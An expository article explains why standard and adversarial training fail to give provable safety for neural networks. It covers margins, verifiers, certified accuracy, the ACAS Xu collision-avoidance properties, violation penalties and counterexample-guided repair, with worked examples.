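# Why standard training fails to satisfy safety specifications, and why adversarial training leaves networks unprovable

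## Safety specifications and what counts as proof

A safety specification for a neural network requires the output to meet a stated condition for every input in a given set. For example, an image classifier might have to give the same answer after any change to a photograph that is too small to see. Engineers usually adjust a network's parameters until its average error on a collection of examples is low, then measure the average error again on new examples. A network with a low average error can still fail badly on rare inputs, and in an aircraft or a medical device those inputs may be the ones that matter.

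Researchers have tried to close this gap in two ways. Adversarial training searches for bad inputs during training and trains the network on the ones it finds. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no bad input exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarially trained networks as strong against attacks but generally difficult for verification programs to certify. This is because a search, a training loss and a proof each establish different things.

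### Networks, specifications and margins

The simplest neural networks pass a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. Training sets the weights and constants. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually computes only weighted sums. In a classifier, these are scores for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. Because weighted sums are linear and ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear. Its graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, which occur at inputs where some neuron switches between zero and positive.

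Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The weight w, which training could change, is set to 1 here. The input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the specification requires f(x) to stay above 0. For x at or below 0, both neurons output zero, so f(x) = 0.1. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first neuron is active, so f(x) = 0.1 + x, which rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Above 0.5, both are active, so f(x) = 0.1 + x − (x − 0.5) = 0.6. The minimum over the whole interval is therefore 0.1, and the specification holds. This proof covers infinitely many inputs with only three cases because the network's slope changes at only two points.

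Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a specification in general as a set of inputs paired with a set of permitted outputs. A counterexample is an input from the first set whose output falls outside the second. To turn this yes-or-no condition into something a computer can optimise, they use a function of the output whose sign shows whether the condition holds. The function's value is the margin, which is positive when the network meets the condition at that input. In the small example, the margin is f(x) itself. Verifying a specification then means finding the lowest margin over the input set. If that minimum is positive, the specification holds, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

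Most of the research concerns local robustness, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines for a single labelled image and a radius ε. The input set contains every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε, and the correct class must have the highest score for every image in the set. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Robustness is hard to achieve even at very small radii. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence, and a second picture, differing by at most 0.0078 in any pixel, that the same classifier labels a race car with equal confidence. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1,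 0.0078 is 2/255, a standard radius in the field's benchmarks.

Other specifications concern physical systems rather than photographs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns that avoid collisions, must never make "clear of conflict" the least recommended advisory when the other aircraft is far away and slow. For a network that steers a drone, the specification may be a stability condition. From every state in a region, the controller must move the system towards lower values of an energy-like function, so that the drone settles instead of drifting off. The margin then depends on the input as well as the output, because the condition compares the state before with the state after. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) treats a similar case, in which a network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum must never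 predict a gain in energy.

### Testing, attacking and verifying

Testing means running the network on sample inputs. It gives a fair estimate of average performance on similar inputs, but it is very weak evidence about a whole input set. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could change only in steps of 1/255, by at most two steps up or down, there would be 5 to the power 3,072 possible images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) therefore starts from the observation that nobody can check all the inputs one at a time.

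An attack searches for counterexamples, using information about the network to choose where to look. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the input set, computes the direction in which a small change to the input would lower the margin fastest (equivalently, raise the loss fastest), and takes a step in that direction. If the step leaves the set, PGD moves back to the nearest point in the set. It then repeats the process. If it reaches an input with a negative margin, that input proves that the network violates the specification, because anyone can run the network on it and check.

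If an attack finds no violation, that proves very little. On the small network above, an attack that starts at x = 0.3 moves left down the slope and stops on the flat stretch at or below 0, where the margin is 0.1. This is the true minimum, but the attack provides no way to confirm that. An attack that starts at x = 0.8 begins on a flat piece, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move. It stays there and returns a lowest margin of 0.6, six times the true value. Practical attacks restart from many points to get round this, but a large network has far more places to get stuck. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially no robustness under stronger ones.

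A verifier is a program that tries to prove the specification for the whole input set, as the three-case argument did. Doing this exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method keeps the running time manageable in the worst case as networks grow. Verifiers therefore use relaxations. A relaxation replaces the exact set of outputs the network can produce, which has a complicated shape, with a simpler set that contains it. If every point of the simpler set meets the condition, so does every real output. But the simpler set may also contain outputs the network never produces, and some of those may break the condition even when no real output does.

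### Why a verifier can return "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never declares a violated specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. A method that computes one relaxation and stops is sound but incomplete. If its lower bound on the margin is positive, the specification is proved. If the bound is negative, the cause might be a real violation or a loose relaxation, so the method should return "unknown". Complete verifiers resolve this ambiguity by splitting the problem into smaller and smaller cases until each one is clear, a procedure called branch and bound. The number of cases can grow exponentially, however, so complete verifiers may also run out of time and return "unknown". When researchers call a network impossible to verify, they normally mean that no available verifier finishes within its time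 limit, though a proof may well exist.

Time limits for verification vary widely. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a verifier to check explanations of what parts of a network do. Each query had 45 seconds of branch and bound, and 1% of cases timed out on handwritten digits, compared with 5% on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground.

In the 2026 annual competition for these programs, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A deliberately minimal entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD, an ordinary attack, then tries two quick relaxations and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the problem. It came close to the winner in finding violations, with 1,007 counterexamples,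 but produced only 544 proofs. Part of this contrast arises because the people who set the problems removed many that a quick relaxation could prove, but it also fits the general experience that proving a property takes more computation than finding a violation.

The competition's rules also reflect that a violation is easier to check than a proof. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. Even a sound algorithm can have bugs in its implementation. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested for these by training networks with 206 planted counterexamples that attacks were unlikely to find, and exposed errors in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. A "proved" from a mature verifier is still far stronger evidence than a failed attack,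 though not quite equivalent to a theorem. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Standard, adversarial and certified accuracy

For classifiers, researchers report these results as percentages of a set of test examples. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered examples that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share for which none of the attacks tried finds a counterexample within radius ε. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves local robustness within its time limit.

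The goal is to measure true robust accuracy, the share of examples for which no counterexample exists. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and co-authors, 2026) uses the same definition and shows that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and adversarial accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because every example that a sound verifier certifies is robust, and adversarial accuracy is an upper bound because any example that an attack breaks is not. The gap between them consists of examples that are neither certified nor broken, whose true status is unknown.

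The width of that band depends on the tools as much as on the network. For one handwritten-digit classifier, Maleki and Adibi report that at most 48% of the inputs could be robust. A comparatively precise verifier certified 22%. Running a cruder, less computationally demanding verifier first, and the precise one only on the remaining inputs, raised the figure to 36% for the same network. The figure rose mainly because the precise verifier had failed to converge on some inputs that the cruder one could certify.

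Certified accuracy measures what someone can currently prove, which is what a guarantee needs, but it is a lower bound on robust accuracy and can rank networks wrongly. Two networks in the competition report illustrate this. Both are trained for verifiability on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a radius of 2/255, and α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. On the narrower network it certified 66.04% and timed out on 6.58%; on the wider one it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. If every image that timed out were in fact robust, the true figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

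### The inequality between the three losses

The same sandwich appears in training, with losses in place of accuracies. A loss is a number that training tries to lower, and for classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. For an example of class y it equals log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)), where s_y is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the scores sᵢ of all the others. It rises whenever a rival gains on the correct class. The worst-case loss is the highest value it takes anywhere in the allowed input set, and computing it exactly is as hard as verification. What can be computed are numbers on either side of it:

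loss at the attack's best input ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ the relaxation's bound

The left-hand inequality holds because the attack's input is one member of the set, and a maximum over the set is at least as large as the value at any member. The right-hand inequality holds because the relaxation covers every output the network can produce and perhaps others, so the maximum over it cannot be lower. In practice, one puts the guaranteed lower bound on each score difference s_y − sᵢ into the cross-entropy formula.

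Adversarial training lowers the left-hand value, which is a lower bound on the true worst case, so the true worst case can still be anywhere above it. Certified training lowers either the right-hand value, which is an upper bound, or a mixture of the two. Lowering the upper bound limits how bad the true worst case can be. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states both bounds and adds that networks trained on the lower bound typically resist the kinds of attack used in their training but are not well suited to formal guarantees.

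The small network shows both gaps. Let the loss be −f(x), so that the specification holds exactly when the worst-case loss is below 0. The attack that got stuck at x = 0.8 finds a loss of −0.6, but the true worst-case loss is −0.1. Interval bound propagation, the simplest relaxation, passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the layers. It guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.4. Since 0.4 is above 0, a verifier that relied on this bound alone would have to return "unknown", even though the specification can be proved in three lines of algebra.

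## Why standard training leaves specifications violated

Standard training lowers an average loss, while a specification limits the worst case. For a network f with adjustable parameters θ, the training objective is:

minimise over θ: the average of L(f_θ(x), y) for pairs (x, y) drawn from D

Here x is an input, y is its label, L is the loss and D is the distribution that the examples come from. Nobody has access to the whole of D, so in practice training uses the average over a finite sample. A specification with input set X has a different form:

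margin(x, f_θ(x)) > 0 for every x in X

The set X appears only in the specification, and D appears only in the objective. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* that training has to both fit the data well and provably limit violations.

The small network from the previous section, f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), can have zero training loss and still violate the specification f(x) > 0. Suppose that the correct outputs are those of the network with w = 1, which meets the specification, and that every training input lies between −1 and 0.5. The second neuron outputs zero on all of these inputs, so w has no effect on the loss. The gradient with respect to w is therefore zero, and training leaves w at its initial value. If that value is 3, the average loss can be exactly zero, yet for x above 0.5 the network computes 1.6 −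 2x, which is negative for every x above 0.8.

Little changes if inputs above 0.5 are rare instead of absent. With w = 3, the squared error never exceeds 1 on the interval, so if one example in a million lies above 0.5, the average squared error is at most one millionth. A training set of 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no such example.

Zero average loss would be enough if D gave positive probability to every small region of X and the labels themselves met the specification. A continuous network whose squared error averaged exactly zero over D would then match the labels everywhere in X, and so meet the specification too. In practice, the data have gaps, the loss stays above zero, and some labels violate the specification.

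### What testing can establish

Testing on fresh examples can estimate how often a network fails. Let p be the probability that a random input from the test distribution violates the specification. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all pass, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5% is ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and approximating ln(1 − p) as −p gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about one in a thousand. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

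Under this rule, n does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, an advantage that verifiers lack. But the bound never reaches zero, and a rate of one in a million may be too high, because a controller that makes one decision a second makes a million in under 12 days.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. If some inputs are up to k times as likely in operation as in testing, the bound rises to 3k/n. There is no bound for inputs that the tests could never have produced, and the failure rate is irrelevant if an attacker chooses the input. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, likewise consider the guarantees of statistical learning theory, which limit the error rate on data like the training data, inherently insufficient for applications in which a specific property has to hold.

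### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example of an accurate network that breaks its specifications comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns to avoid mid-air collisions. It is a version of ACAS X, a newer design for the collision-warning system that large commercial aircraft must carry. The developers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table by reproducing its advice, and these take up less than 3 MB in total.

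*Reluplex* (2017) describes the networks and introduces a complete verifier for them, also called Reluplex. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best action. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3.

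Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Had every one ended well, and had each been an independent draw, the 3/n rule would limit the failure rate to two per million encounters of the simulated kind. *Reluplex* calls this kind of testing insufficient for showing that no faulty behaviour exists, because the networks accept a continuous range of inputs. The verifier instead checked ten properties, each on the networks to which it applied:

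| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks checked | Result in *Reluplex* |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| φ2 | Similar situation: clear of conflict is never the worst-rated action | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is never the best-rated action | 42 | 42 proved |
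| φ4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: same requirement as φ3 | 42 | 42 proved |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left again | 1 | Violated |
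| φ9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

These proofs were slow, with the 41 for φ1 taking about four and a half days of computing in total. Six years later, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) reports, crediting the Reluplex team, that 36 of the 45 networks violate at least one of their properties and the other nine are safe. Nearly all of the 36 violate φ2. *Reluplex* found 35 networks that do, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) found 34. A rounding bug may explain the difference, since *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex returned false counterexamples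 on two safe networks.

### What a violation means in the air

The violations of φ2 are less alarming than the headline figure suggests. The property applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Even at the highest speed the networks accept, the two aircraft would take at least 44 seconds to meet. A network that violates φ2 rates "clear of conflict" below all four turns, so the likely result is an unnecessary turn. *Reluplex* reports that this was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to keep turning even though the intruder is far away.

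Property φ3 covers a much more dangerous case. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, and the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from collision. A "clear of conflict" advisory there could be fatal, and Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks it checked would give one. The violation of φ8 was a genuine error. The counterexample showed that the network's output differed from the lookup table's, which simulations had also revealed. The developers planned to retrain the network.

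The ranking of the lower-rated actions can matter too. Leino and colleagues point out that the intruder's position is uncertain because of the sensors, so the system weights each action's scores by the probability of each possible situation and picks the action with the best total. A bad score for "clear of conflict" in one possible situation can therefore change the advice even if that situation is not the real one.

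A network can therefore choose the right action and still violate φ2. Leino and colleagues give an example in which the highest score is best, the reverse of the usual convention. "Clear of conflict" scores 100, the four turns score 900, 300, 140 and 500, and the turn with 900 is correct. This output counts as a success in a test of accuracy, but it violates φ2 because it ranks "clear of conflict" last.

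Violations are fairly common inside the region that φ2 covers. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) reports exact rates of 1.43%, 0.15% and 2.20% for three of the networks, assuming every input in the region is equally likely. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* gives a rate of at least 2.35% for a fourth network. At a rate of 1.43%, about 210 random tests in the region would have a 95% chance of finding a violation.

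But few tests land in the region. It covers 7.9% of the range of distances, 5% of the range of the aircraft's own speed and 5% of the range of the intruder's speed, which multiply to about one part in 5,000 of the input space. A violation rate of 1.43% inside the region therefore becomes about three in a million overall, and testers who sampled the whole space evenly would need about a million tests for the same 95% chance. Leino and colleagues measure accuracy on 5,000 evenly sampled points per network, and on average only about one of those would fall in the region.

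Verification methods can also bound the violation rate with certainty instead of 95% confidence. For the network with the 1.43% rate, the program by Boetius and colleagues showed that the rate was between 0.17% and 2.92% in ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% in an hour. Another program took almost nine hours to compute the exact rate. These results are useful where some failures are tolerable, but they still depend on an assumption about how likely each input is.

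### Why prohibitions still need data

Even if average loss is the wrong target, most safety specifications contain too little information to replace the training data. Property φ3 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on, but it does not specify which of the four turns is right. A network that always recommended a strong left turn would satisfy φ3 and φ4, but it would be useless because aircraft following its advice would keep circling.

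Other properties, such as φ6 and φ10, would catch this network, but each covers a limited region and applies to only one of the 45 networks. Leino and colleagues conclude that developers still need labelled examples to train a network to choose among the permitted actions. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, see leaving this choice open as deliberate, because engineers want to exclude unsafe actions without prescribing a controller's behaviour in every situation. Training therefore needs both the data and the specification.

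### Adding a penalty for violations

The most direct way to combine standard training with a specification is to add a second term to the loss that is zero when the network meets the specification and grows with the size of the violation. Researchers call this property-driven training. Specifications often contain "and" and "or", so researchers use methods called differentiable logics to turn a logical formula into a number that gradient descent can lower.

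One of them, DL2, turns the condition a ≤ b into the penalty max(0, a − b). It adds the penalties of two conditions joined by "and", because the sum is zero only if both are zero. It multiplies them for "or", because the product is zero if either is zero. Property φ2 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be lower than that of at least one turn, which is four conditions joined by "or". If "clear of conflict" scores 2, 1, 3 and 1 points higher than the four turns, the penalty is 2 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 6. Raising any one turn's score to equal that of "clear of conflict" brings the penalty to zero.

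The choice of logic affects training. If "clear of conflict" is only 0.1 above each turn, the product of the four differences is 0.0001 and its gradient is almost as small, so training pushes very weakly just before the condition is met. Fuzzy logics instead give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One common version takes the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and", so for an "or", training pushes only on the alternative that is already closest to true. Flinkow and colleagues cite proofs that no differentiable logic can have all the desirable properties.

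Whatever the logic, training can compute the penalty only at particular inputs. In the small network with w = 3, a natural penalty is max(0, −f(x)). The output is positive at the sample points −0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so the penalty is zero and training changes nothing, even though the network fails everywhere above 0.8. Adding a sample point at 0.9, where the output is −0.2, makes the penalty positive, and training then lowers w. But it stops at w = 2.5, where f(0.9) = 0, and the network still fails at x = 1, where the output is −0.15.

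So the penalty has the same gap as the original loss. In their work on repairing networks, Boetius and colleagues describe this gap as the difference between two optimisation problems. One has a constraint for each of the infinitely many inputs in the set, and the other keeps only finitely many of them. A solution to the second problem may violate any of the omitted constraints.

Flinkow and colleagues try to narrow the gap by looking for bad points. At each training step they run a version of PGD inside the specification's input set and compute the penalty at the worst input it finds. They tested this on a simulated gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A small network reads six measurements of the drone's motion and position and shifts its centre of mass so that it follows a straight descending line. The researchers wrote four rules for it and trained a separate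 network for each. They then checked each rule at random inputs and at inputs chosen by PGD:

| Rule for the drone | Standard training: random inputs / attacked inputs | With DL2 penalty: random inputs / attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 96.88% / 34.38% | 100% / 98.44% |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: moderate output | 23.44% / 0% | 100% / 95.31% |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% / 0% | 100% / 95.31% |
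| Close to the line: small input changes cause only small output changes | 57.81% / 0% | 100% / 71.88% |

Standard training did very badly on three of the four rules, even at random inputs. With the penalty, every rule held at 100% of the random inputs, but PGD still found violations of all four, and for the last rule it succeeded in more than a quarter of cases. A fuzzy logic raised that rule's score under attack from 71.88% to 93.75%, though for the second rule all the fuzzy logics did worse than DL2.

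The perfect scores on random inputs are weak evidence. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test cases per rule, and 64 passes can rule out only failure rates above about 4.6%. The scores under attack are more informative, but they are only upper limits because the researchers did not run a verifier. They acknowledge that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees.

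A second experiment used handwritten digits, with a rule that no score may change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. The network with standard training classified 99.30% of the test images correctly. It satisfied the rule at 85.64% of random inputs, but at only 0.49% of the inputs that PGD found. Training with the DL2 penalty raised the share of PGD inputs that satisfied the rule to 92.38% and lowered accuracy to 96.96%. The drone controllers also lost precision, with errors 1.8 to 6 times as large as under standard training.

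Qin and colleagues used a verifier to compare two networks trained to predict the motion of a damped pendulum, one with a penalty that encouraged physically consistent energy and one without. The two had similar accuracy on test data. The verifier proved that the predicted energy never rises within a region around the test point for 64.16% of points with the first network and 34.53% with the second. The verifier was incomplete, so the remaining points are not necessarily violations. But over 200 successive predictions, the first network's pendulum came to rest, as a real one would, while the second network's kept swinging.

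### When the labels contradict the specification

In the cases so far, some network could in principle satisfy both the labels and the specification, but sometimes no such network exists. Suppose a fraction q of the examples have inputs in the specified set and labels that the specification forbids. Any network that meets the specification gets all of these examples wrong, and its accuracy is at most 1 − q. So a network with perfect accuracy must violate the specification. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser would resolve this conflict.

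Local robustness can create this conflict even if every label is correct. If two images with different labels differ by no more than 2ε in any pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. Robustness around both images would require the network to give that midpoint two different labels.

When a label conflicts with the specification, training with a penalty for violations can produce an output that satisfies neither. Suppose the label at some input is −0.2 but the specification requires a positive output, and training minimises 0.9 times the squared error plus 0.1 times the penalty max(0, −f), where f is the network's output. The minimum is at an output of about −0.14, which neither matches the label nor meets the specification. If the squared error has a weight of about 0.71 or less and the penalty has the rest, the output rises to 0, the edge of what the specification allows,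 and is even further from the label. Leino and colleagues, whose method corrects a network's outputs while it is running, put safety first in such cases. They prove that their correction preserves accuracy only if the correct answers are compatible with the specification.

Someone then has to decide whether the labels or the specification should change. In the ACAS Xu project, the developers planned to retrain the network that broke φ8, while the violations of φ2 were accepted. The training data have not been released, so it is not publicly known whether the lookup table itself ranks "clear of conflict" last in some of the situations φ2 covers. If it does, a network that reproduced the table more faithfully would also violate φ2.

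## Retraining on counterexamples

A penalty for violations acts only at the inputs that training samples, so the natural next step is to search for another violation and train again. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided training, or counterexample-guided repair if it starts from a network that already does its job well:

1. Train the network.
2. Search the input set for a counterexample.
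3. If the search finds one, add it to the training data, or add a requirement that the network meet the condition at that input.
4. Retrain, then return to step 2.

In the small network from the earlier sections, training on x = 0.9 lowered w from 3 to 2.5 but left a violation at x = 1. If a second search returns x = 1, retraining on both points lowers w to just under 2.2. The output is then positive on the whole interval, so a third search finds no counterexample. If the first search had returned x = 1, the worst counterexample, one round of retraining would have been enough.

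Adding a counterexample to the training data requires a correct output for it, which the specification may not provide, as with ACAS Xu's property φ3. Training can instead add a requirement at that input and penalize the network for violating it, which works without knowing the best output.

What the loop can guarantee depends on how it searches for counterexamples. An attack can miss them, so a loop that ends when the attack fails gives only weak evidence that the network meets its specification. With a complete verifier, the loop can end only with a proof for the whole input set, regardless of how the network was trained. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the same loop for functions that certify a system's stability, alternating between training on samples and using a solver to check the full model.

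When retraining ends with a network that meets the full specification, that network can also be optimal among those that do. This holds if each round finds the best network, by some measure such as training loss, among those that meet the condition at the counterexamples found so far. Every network that meets the full specification is in that group, so none of them can be better than the group's best. Boetius and colleagues prove this and show that it also holds for local optima, which are usually the best that neural network training can achieve.

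### Augmenting the data for a car detector

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested a retraining loop without a verifier on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in road images. They built a generator that pastes one to three cars onto a background. Fourteen numbers determine each image's background, car positions, brightness, contrast and other properties. Because the generator places the cars, every counterexample comes with the correct boxes as its label.

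The team trained the detector on 1,500 random images and tested it on another 750. Its precision (the share of its boxes that matched a car) was 98.47%, and its recall (the share of cars it found) was 98.43%. They counted an image as a counterexample if its precision or recall fell below 75%. Random sampling still found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 tries.

They then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, added half of them to the training data and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they trained a network with ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing images. The gains below are averages over five test sets of counterexamples, in percentage points:

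| Images added to the training data | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 4.91 | 4.46 |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 14.43 | 14.56 |
| Counterexamples from random sampling, kept a minimum distance apart | 14.95 | 14.26 |
| Counterexamples from an evenly spread sequence | 16.05 | 14.57 |
| Counterexamples from sampling that adapts towards failures | 16.11 | 6.18 |

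Counterexamples clearly helped more than altered copies of old images. But some of the advantage may come from having new images at all, because the team didn't test adding 750 new images chosen at random.

In a further experiment, the team repeated the loop. Generating counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Precision on the original test set reached 99.65%, but the search still found images on which the best second-round network had a precision of only 53.08%. The best third-round network reached 87.91% on these images, but precision fell from 86.45% to 83.77% on the first round's test counterexamples and from 82.23% to 80.98% on the second's. These drops are small and may be noise, but they occurred even though similar counterexamples from those rounds were still in the training data.

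Dreossi and colleagues call the growing search time an "informal, empirical measure" of assurance. It indicates that failures have become rarer under one sampling method, but it cannot show that none remain. The result also applies only to images the generator can produce, and the team left real photographs for later work.

A complete verifier would not have been easy to add. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a software toolkit that includes this kind of augmentation. The researchers consider a formal specification for perception extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. Nobody has a formula that determines which arrays of pixels show a car. The toolkit therefore applies the specification to the whole vehicle, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from traffic cones, and searches for violations in a simulator. In one search, the network failed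 to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, and the simulated vehicle crashed.

### How many points would be enough

Checking a finite set of points can prove a specification if the margin cannot change too quickly between them. Suppose the margin is at least 0.1 at every checked point and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, where the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate. The margin then cannot turn negative within 0.1/10 = 0.01 of a checked point, so each checked point covers a cube with sides of 0.02. Spanning the interval from −1 to 1 takes 100 such sides, so covering that range in five dimensions takes 100⁵, or ten billion, points.

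Ten billion evaluations are feasible for a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, but each additional input multiplies that number by 100. Ten inputs would need 10²⁰ evaluations, and the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would need 10⁶¹⁴⁴. The argument also relies on the margin's rate of change never exceeding 10. Sampling cannot establish this, because the margin might change faster somewhere between the samples. Proving the limit for the whole input set is itself a verification problem.

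Retraining on counterexamples tends to guarantee the condition only in a very small cube around each repaired point, because training can stop as soon as the condition holds at the point itself. In their experiments on neural networks, Boetius and colleagues required a margin of only 0.0001 at each counterexample. If the margin can change by up to 10 per unit of distance, the condition is guaranteed only in a cube with sides of 0.00002, and a new counterexample could lie just outside it.

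### How a repair can break something else

Retraining can also create violations at inputs that previously met the specification. If the first neuron in the small network has its own weight v, which has been 1 so far, then f(x) = 0.1 + v·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5). With w = 3, training could repair the violation at x = 1 by raising v to just above 1.4 instead of lowering w. This would raise the output at x = 0.5 from 0.6 to just above 0.8, which would be a new violation if the specification also capped the output at 0.7.

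In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) attribute part of the difficulty to the way a weight in a ReLU network affects both a neuron's output and the inputs for which the neuron is on. In their example, a neuron switches on at x = 1. Doubling one of its weights changes the network's output above 1, as intended, but it also makes the neuron switch on at 0.5, which changes the output between 0.5 and 1.

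Such side effects are common in practice. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods for correcting misclassifications on five image datasets. One method, Editable Training, corrected 36.49% of a network's errors but introduced new errors on 12.39% of all test images. The network had originally misclassified about 34% of the images, so the corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out, and accuracy stayed at about 65.5%.

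Another method in the study, HUDD, resembles the counterexample loop more closely. It groups the images that a network gets wrong, picks representative failures from each group and retrains on similar images. HUDD was among the best methods for overall accuracy, but it made the networks easier to attack in every case. You et al. suggest that training on a limited number of failures led to overfitting. Of the 63 combinations of methods and datasets they could test, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. These methods target misclassifications instead of violations of formal specifications, but the study shows why a repaired network needs to be rechecked on everything it did correctly before.

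### Whether the loop has to end

Since each repair can create new violations, the loop might never finish. Boetius and colleagues study this by writing repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: J(θ), subject to margin(x, f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

As before, θ stands for the network's parameters and X for the input set, while J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task, for example by its training loss. A margin of exactly zero counts as meeting the condition. Of these infinitely many constraints, each round of the loop keeps only those at the counterexamples found so far, and the verifier then looks for an input that violates one of the others. Whether a finite number of rounds always suffices depends on the model, the input set and the counterexamples that the verifier returns:

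| Model | Input set | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | The worst one | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | The worst one, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst one | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst one | No |
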